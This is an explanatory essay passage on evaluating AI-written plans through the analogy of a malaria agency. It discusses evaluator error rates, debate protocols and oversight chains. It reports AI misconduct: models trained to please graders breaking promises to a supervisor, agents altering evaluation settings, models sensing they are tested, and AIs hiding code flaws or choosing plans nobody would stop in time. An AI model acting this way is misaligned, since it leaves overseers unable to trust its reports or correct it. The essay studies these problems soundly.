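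Both could be right about different fields. Engineers can check a bridge design quickly because they have a well-tested theory of how steel behaves under load. Nobody has an equally good theory of how an island's mosquitoes, fishing crews and voters will behave over ten years.

### When good plans are rare

Wentworth also argues that good plans are rare. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a dialogue paraphrased from a real conversation, he imagines somebody who asks an oracle for 100 plans to cure cancer and expects about half of them to be reasonable. He thinks this is far too hopeful, because most possible plans don't work and most of those that do work by acquiring resources and power. Few ways of acquiring power respect everything people care about, because human values take a lot of information to specify. A careful reader who rejects every harmful plan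 may therefore have to read a huge number before reaching a good one.

Even an accurate evaluator struggles under these conditions. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 drafts are good, and that the evaluator passes 90% of good drafts and 5% of flawed ones. It passes 9 good drafts and about 50 flawed ones, so a draft that passes has only a 15% chance of being good. In general, if a fraction g of the drafts is good, and the evaluator passes a fraction t of the good drafts and f of the flawed ones,

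P(good | passed) = gt / (gt + (1 − g)f)

For a passed draft to be as likely good as flawed, the evaluator would have to cut f, the share of flawed drafts it passes, from 5% to about 0.9%. A better drafter would help more. If half of the drafts were good, about 95% of those the same evaluator passed would be good.

So a lot depends on how rare good plans are. Wentworth's argument concerns all possible plans, but a trained drafter doesn't pick from those at random. Ngo, whose discussion with Yudkowsky prompted the dialogue, pointed out in the comments that the same argument would apply to beating a chess grandmaster, where it clearly fails. He guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics. He was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy, but he saw nothing in the dialogue to show whether it holds for curing cancer.

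Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Eliminating malaria is hard and not at all isolated, but some countries have done it, so a capable drafter's success rate is probably well above one in 100.

### Second opinions and small steps

If a draft that passes one check has only a 15% chance of being good, the agency can have a second evaluator check it. If the second evaluator has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 8 good drafts and 2.5 flawed ones pass both checks, so a draft that passes both has a 77% chance of being good. A third such evaluator raises the chance to 98%. But if 60% of the flawed drafts that pass the first check also pass the second, about 30 flawed drafts pass both, and the chance is only 21%.

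AI evaluators may well make the same mistakes as each other. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons, including shared training data and the use of copies of the same model. It gives the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is safe. Together the papers look very convincing, but they may all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Human reviewers share biases too. In the malaria case, suppose ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they are all using the same faulty map of the fishing villages, and the flaw is invisible on that map, the chance is at least 5%.

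The agency can also test part of a plan before adopting the rest. Suppose 80% of flawed plans and 10% of good ones would fail a year's trial in one district. A plan that passed one evaluator and then the trial would have about a 45% chance of being good.

Whether a 15% chance is enough to start a trial depends on what a mistake would cost. If a good plan gains G and a flawed one loses L, going ahead pays on average when

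P(good) > L / (G + L)

If a trial could gain 10 and the agency can abandon it at a loss of 1, it is worth starting when the chance of success is above 9%. If releasing gene-drive mosquitoes could gain the same 10 but lose 100, the agency should be at least 91% sure of success. Armesto and Kolb include a similar rule in their framework, requiring more confidence for more serious actions.

Working in stages may also change which plans a very capable drafter offers. Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop after the first two deaths, so the plan would fail, and an AI looking for effective plans wouldn't propose it. The AI would instead look for plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. In the malaria campaign, that could mean a plan that does well in its trial district and causes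 harm only once it covers the whole island.

Armstrong adds that reviewers would probably have to judge a summary, since the full plan might be a long series of computer commands, grants and emails. Writing an honest and useful summary then becomes nearly the whole problem. His argument assumes that the AI considers readers' reactions when it ranks plans. One commenter replied that a tool that simply reports the highest-scoring plans would not do this. Drexler hoped to get the same result by scoring plans as if people had already adopted them.

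### Single steps and whole plans

Armesto and Kolb give a simple example of why judging each step separately fails when an agency works in small steps. A company may allow an employee to draft payments and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment.

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in *PlanGuard*, using plans for household robots and similar machines. In one example, a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe in a picture of the kitchen taken beforehand, but together they could start a fire. The researchers collected nearly 16,000 plans from six AI planners. Three AI judges voted on whether each plan was safe, and human experts reviewed the 1,992 plans set aside for testing.

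They then trained a small model, PlanGuard-2B, to judge a whole plan from the picture, the instruction and the list of steps. It was right 87% of the time, compared with about 80% each for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 61% for an existing guard model that judged one step at a time.

A harder test used 50 pairs of plans. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe plan for the same instruction and starting picture, and every step of the unsafe plan looked safe on its own. Guessing would score 50%. PlanGuard-2B scored 56% when it judged the steps separately and 67% when it judged whole plans. The published scores imply that judging whole plans raised the number of unsafe plans it caught from 30 to 44 out of 50. When judging whole plans, it also rejected 27 of the 50 safe plans.

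So reading the whole plan clearly helps, but this evaluator passed only 46% of the safe plans in the hard test and 12% of the unsafe ones. If the agency used an evaluator with those rates on 1,000 drafts of which 10 were good, it would pass about 5 good drafts and 119 flawed ones. A larger model trained the same way might do better, but a malaria campaign has dangers that no picture of the island would show.

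### AI help for the judge

People judging plans without much help often miss serious flaws, as they did in the experiments with everyday plans and writing tasks. AI could help them, but it may be weaker than the AI that wrote the plan. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of mismatch with four games. In each game, one or more AI models play the Guard, who tries to maintain oversight, and others play the Houdini, who tries to defeat it.

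In the debate game, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question and the Guard picks a winner. Guards did better as their general ability rose, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. In another game, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code. Extra ability helped Houdinis more than Guards in this game. Stronger Houdinis did better mainly because they more often produced a flaw that worked, and they were no better at hiding the working flaws.

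The models were only following instructions, and a model that tried to deceive its judge without being told to might behave differently. Still, the contrast between the games suggests that the agency should choose forms of review in which extra ability helps the judge more than the drafter.

Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose one AI claims that a malaria plan will work and breaks this claim into smaller ones. Another AI attacks one of them, the first breaks that one down further, and they continue until they disagree about something a human judge can check, such as whether a northern clinic has a working refrigerator. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole plan. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard ones that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

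Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules to deal with it:

1. A prover breaks the main claim into subclaims.
2. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

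The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. If neither AI can locate it, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the original theorem that came from how they had defined stability.

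Long plans can easily fail this condition. A plan that works only if 100 independent claims all hold has a 90% chance of success if each claim is 99.9% likely, but only 37% if each is 99% likely. Hardly anyone can tell those two levels of confidence apart, so the method would reject even an excellent plan. A plan with some slack, in which any two of three control methods would be enough, has a better chance.

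The proof also assumes that people answer the final, small questions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible, because some small questions are still matters of judgement on which experts disagree. One such question may be how much the agency can learn about the north from an insecticide trial in the south. Bowkis and colleagues also think existing debate methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

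### Judging research and judging strategy

AI developers already face a version of the agency's problem, because they want AI to do alignment research and must judge the results. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, evaluators check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they can use experiments, predictions and mathematics, which have a good track record. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think and argue, and disagreements have often lasted for centuries. Carlsmith puts philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and overall strategies in the conceptual group.

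The health agency has work of all these kinds. It can score a delivery schedule by its cost and test bed nets with a trial, but the ten-year strategy is mostly conceptual. The island will either eliminate malaria or not, so there will eventually be a right answer, but the agency will learn it ten years after it has to choose.

AI has made the most obvious progress on tasks that can be scored. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train language models out of failures such as deception and flattery. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers on safety benchmarks, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. There is no such benchmark for strategies, so this result doesn't show that anybody could recognise an equally good strategy.

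Carlsmith points out that evaluators can examine the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent and the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager who knows that a programmer is honest only has to find accidental bugs, which are easier to spot than deliberately hidden ones. If the agency had good evidence that its drafter wasn't trying to mislead anyone, a less capable evaluator might be enough.

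Carlsmith thinks AI developers have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He would begin with experimental research and use it to improve methods for judging conceptual research. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets reviewers find them. They could also build simulated societies and test whether reviewers can predict the effects of a policy. The agency could test its evaluators on a simulated island in the same way. This would be a useful measure of how well they find problems the simulation's designers included, but they might still miss problems the designers forgot.

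### Drafters that learn what the grader likes

The calculation with 1,000 drafts assumed that the evaluator would always pass 5% of flawed plans. That rate is likely to rise if developers train the drafter to get past the evaluator. This training rewards any flawed draft that passes, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the evaluator misses, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. If the rate rose to 50%, about 495 flawed drafts would pass along with 9 good ones, so fewer than 2% of passing drafts would be good.

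Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse.

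Both copies then faced a coding job that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finished work broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. With an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later.

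Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in coding style. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model they also studied, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests. These results show that a model can become much more sensitive to its grader during training that nobody designed for that purpose, but they don't show how released models behave after safety training.

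A drafter optimized for the evaluator's approval and one optimized to help the agency will write the same plans whenever the evaluator's preferences match the agency's, so passing the evaluation doesn't show which kind of drafter wrote the plan. The agency could use one evaluator for training and a separate one for the final decision, but this works only while the drafter can't predict the second one's preferences. A system that acts in the world might also tamper with its evaluation instead of improving its work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents altered evaluation settings on the company's own computers.

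### Who evaluates the evaluator?

An AI that judges malaria plans may have faults, so somebody has to judge it too. If another AI does that, it also needs an evaluator, which creates a second regress similar to the planning regress. Adding evaluators never removes the need to trust something, and it helps only if each new judgement is easier or more reliable than the one it supports.

A commenter under *Tools versus agents* proposed a chain in which people monitor one AI, which monitors a more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues analyse such chains using Elo scores, which come from chess. If H is the Houdini's score in a game and G is the Guard's,

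P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Suppose the AI that needs oversight is 600 points more capable than the AI people trust, and each point of capability adds one point of skill at the game. Suppose also that the game favours the Guard by 300 points when both sides are equally capable. Direct oversight leaves the Guard 300 points behind, with a 15% chance of winning. With two intermediate AIs there are three games, and the Guard is 100 points ahead in each, with a 64% chance of winning. But the Guard must win all three, so the chain works only 26% of the time. Adding a fourth game lowers this to 24%.

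Engels and colleagues estimated the best oversight success rate in each of their games for a 400-point gap in capability. It was 9.4% in a simulated escape, 10% for hidden code flaws, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, and 51.7% in debate. Even 51.7% is poor, because a judge who picks at random wins half of the debates. The estimates come from fitted curves, since nobody ran the full chains. They also assume an opponent that is trying to win. A well-meaning drafter that makes honest mistakes should be easier to oversee, but the agency would need to know that its drafter was well-meaning, which is one of the things it wanted the evaluators to find out.

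Tests can sometimes replace a further evaluator. If the agency plants known flaws in 300 plans and the evaluator catches them all, the agency can be 95% confident that the evaluator misses fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind. It can count the evaluator's mistakes without understanding how the evaluator works. But the test doesn't cover flaws that nobody thought to plant, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Some models studied by Højmark and colleagues treated an obvious conflict between user and grader as a trap, and sided with the user because they thought this would score better. The researchers used invented training documents partly to avoid this problem.

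The regress can end more firmly for some parts of a plan. A short program can check the spraying timetable, and several programmers can read the program. Someone can visit the northern clinic and look at the refrigerator. The agency can also learn from the results of steps it can undo. If malaria falls in the trial district and stays down for three years, the agency needs an accurate count of cases and a fair comparison with other districts, but it no longer needs anyone to predict whether the plan will work there. The results of a gene drive come only after the agency can no longer reverse it, so the agency would have to rely on the last evaluator in the chain, whose blind spots nobody had checked.
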